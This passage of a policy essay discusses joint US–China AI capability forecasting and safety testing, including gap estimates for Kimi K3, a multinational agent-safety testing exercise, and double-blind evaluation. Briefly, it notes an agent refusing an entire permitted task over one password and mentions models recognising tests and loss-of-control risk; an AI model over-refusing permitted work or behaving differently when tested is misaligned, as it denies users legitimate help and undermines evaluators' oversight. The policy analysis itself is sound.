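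Both accounts can be right, because the lead depends on the skill. Moonshot's critics offer one reason for the difference. They accuse the company of training Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model that blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. By another measure, benchmark scores, Bloomberg Intelligence put top Chinese models only about 3 percent behind in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A joint report that gave one number for "the gap" would mislead most of its readers.

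### When the testers disagree about safety

It is harder to agree on whether an AI agent behaved safely than on whether it solved a maths problem. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States and China did not take part. In one strand, the testers gave two agents tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or private information. Two other AI models and human reviewers judged the results.

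The agents did badly. According to UK AISI, the best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other. The figure was about 99 percent in an earlier exercise that used conversations, though the comparison is rough because the models and topics differed.

The testers also counted how often the AI judges and the human reviewers disagreed. The reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement. More discussion will not remove every disagreement. If a user asks an agent to post a file of messages and one message contains a password, an agent that refuses the whole job fails under the exercise's rules, but a cautious reviewer might call the refusal safe. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) cite such differences as a source of inconsistent results, and ran a further joint test of how agents handle sensitive data.

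### Proposals beyond joint testing

The broadest agreement between American and Chinese experts is about what to study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They took part as individuals. Two came from a research academy under China's industry ministry, but the list of contributors includes nobody from a US government agency. The organisers sent a draft to all participants, revised it over several rounds and kept the points of broad consensus.

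The document usefully lists joint projects, such as developing tests that models can't recognise as tests. But parties can agree that a question matters without committing to an answer. Casper and Mindermann call for agreed risk thresholds without setting any, and say that assessing the risk of losing control is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could see some of what tests of open-weight models miss, as METR did at Anthropic. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 also encourages companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

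None of this reassures Beijing, which can't inspect the results. Casper and Mindermann suggest "double-blind" testing, in which evaluators can't copy the model and developers can't see exactly which tests they run. In principle, evaluators from a third country could test both rivals' models this way, but neither government has agreed to admit them.

Incident reports would give forecasters evidence of failures outside the laboratory. The US–China incident channel still has no public reporting rules. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes starting with limited, partly public information about incidents and adding to it gradually. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret at first, because it could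 mean more failures or more honest reporting.

A more basic obstacle to agreeing on thresholds with Beijing is that Washington keeps its own threshold secret. The June order defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified test of cyber abilities, since publishing the threshold might reveal American methods.

It is also unclear who would run a joint test. The Asia Society's analysts argue that neither government has a body with both the skill to test models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI has the skill but can't block a release. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations, although the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July. China has no evaluator with clear authority.

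### Who signs, and how often

Governments could approve the test methods and the measured scores, and leave the forecast to scientists who sign it in their own names. Some AI forecasts have gone out of date in less time than it would take governments to approve one line by line, as the climate panel does with its summaries. Line-by-line approval would also let officials bargain over the predicted date, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may skew joint reports towards national interests. But a forecast signed only by scientists would carry less weight in negotiations, because neither government would have accepted it.

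Minority estimates should appear in full. If six forecasters expect a capability in 3 years and four expect it in 10, the average is 5.8 years, which none of them expects. Readers would also want to know whether the forecasters split by nationality, as American and Soviet seismologists did in 1959.

New scores could come out after each major model release, and a new forecast could follow whenever the scores fall outside the old forecast's range. CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month lag was already in doubt by July.

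For open-weight models, there is little reason to hide anything except the held-back tasks. Publishing code and logs would avoid the secrecy of 1988 and let researchers in any country repeat the tests.

The two governments would find it easier to agree on a response before they knew the results, because neither would know which of them the results would embarrass. The agreement would have to allow for measurement error, though. Suppose a score above 50 percent triggers an alert, and the standard error is 3 points. A model whose true score is 47 percent will trigger a false alarm in about 16 percent of tests. Requiring two independent tests to score above 50 percent cuts that to 2.5 percent, but a model with a true score of 53 percent would then be missed 29 percent of the time instead of 16. Washington and Moscow made no accusations over the Kearsarge readings above 150 kilotons, but they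 might have been less tolerant if a high reading had automatically triggered a penalty.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its safety work depend on concessions from the other, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each government could still announce in advance what it would do in response to a given score. Governments acting in parallel would give up some bargaining power, but a quarrel over tariffs would be less likely to stop their safety work.

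### The case against a joint forecast

Joint work could give away useful secrets. Testers need techniques for drawing the best performance out of a model, and these can also make the model more useful. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks. A developer can also use a good test of a dangerous ability as a target. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider joint evaluations harder for rivals than research on verification or shared protocols, which counts against the design above.

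Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that some leakage is worth accepting, and that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can reliably calculate such percentages in advance. A more practical answer is to begin with open-weight models and established methods. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models suit a low-trust relationship because researchers anywhere can inspect them. It also warns that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. The 2024 pilot showed that friendly governments can share code and logs, but the United States and China have not tried it with each other.

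A joint forecast could also lend authority to a wrong date. If two governments endorsed 2029, for example, the date would look more certain than the evidence allows, and officials might plan around it. Publishing ranges and dissents would help. The economist Anton Korinek, who works on AI's economic effects at the Anthropic Institute, advises policymakers to "prepare for a range, not for a point forecast". The missile gap is a reason to doubt that they would follow this advice. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving officials different versions of the same forecast and asking what they would do.

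The most serious objection is that the forecast could persuade a rival to speed up. A finding that China was three months behind instead of eight might encourage Beijing and alarm Washington. The arrival of Kimi K3 had some of this effect without any joint report. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research institute, describes shock in Silicon Valley and an escalating debate in Washington. Supporters can reply that both governments already read each other's public estimates, and that a joint one might at least correct exaggerations. But Kennedy did not reverse his build-up after the missile gap estimates were corrected in 1961. Conditional forecasts might help, but only if each government could check that the other was slowing down. No one has tested whether a joint AI forecast would slow a race or speed it up.

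Some people doubt that the two sides are ready for anything so ambitious. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the necessary data did not exist, and that he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. His objection applies more to starting with a treaty or a forecast than to joint measurement, which could supply some of the missing data.

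Finally, a government that does not want to act can always ask for another study, as the Reagan administration asked for better measurements of Soviet tests. Delay would be even easier to justify with an AI forecast, because forecasters will always have another model to test. The two governments could limit delay by setting a publication date in advance and starting on measures that don't depend on the forecast, such as rules for reporting incidents. Neither has publicly committed to this, so no one can say whether they would keep such a commitment if the forecast were inconvenient.
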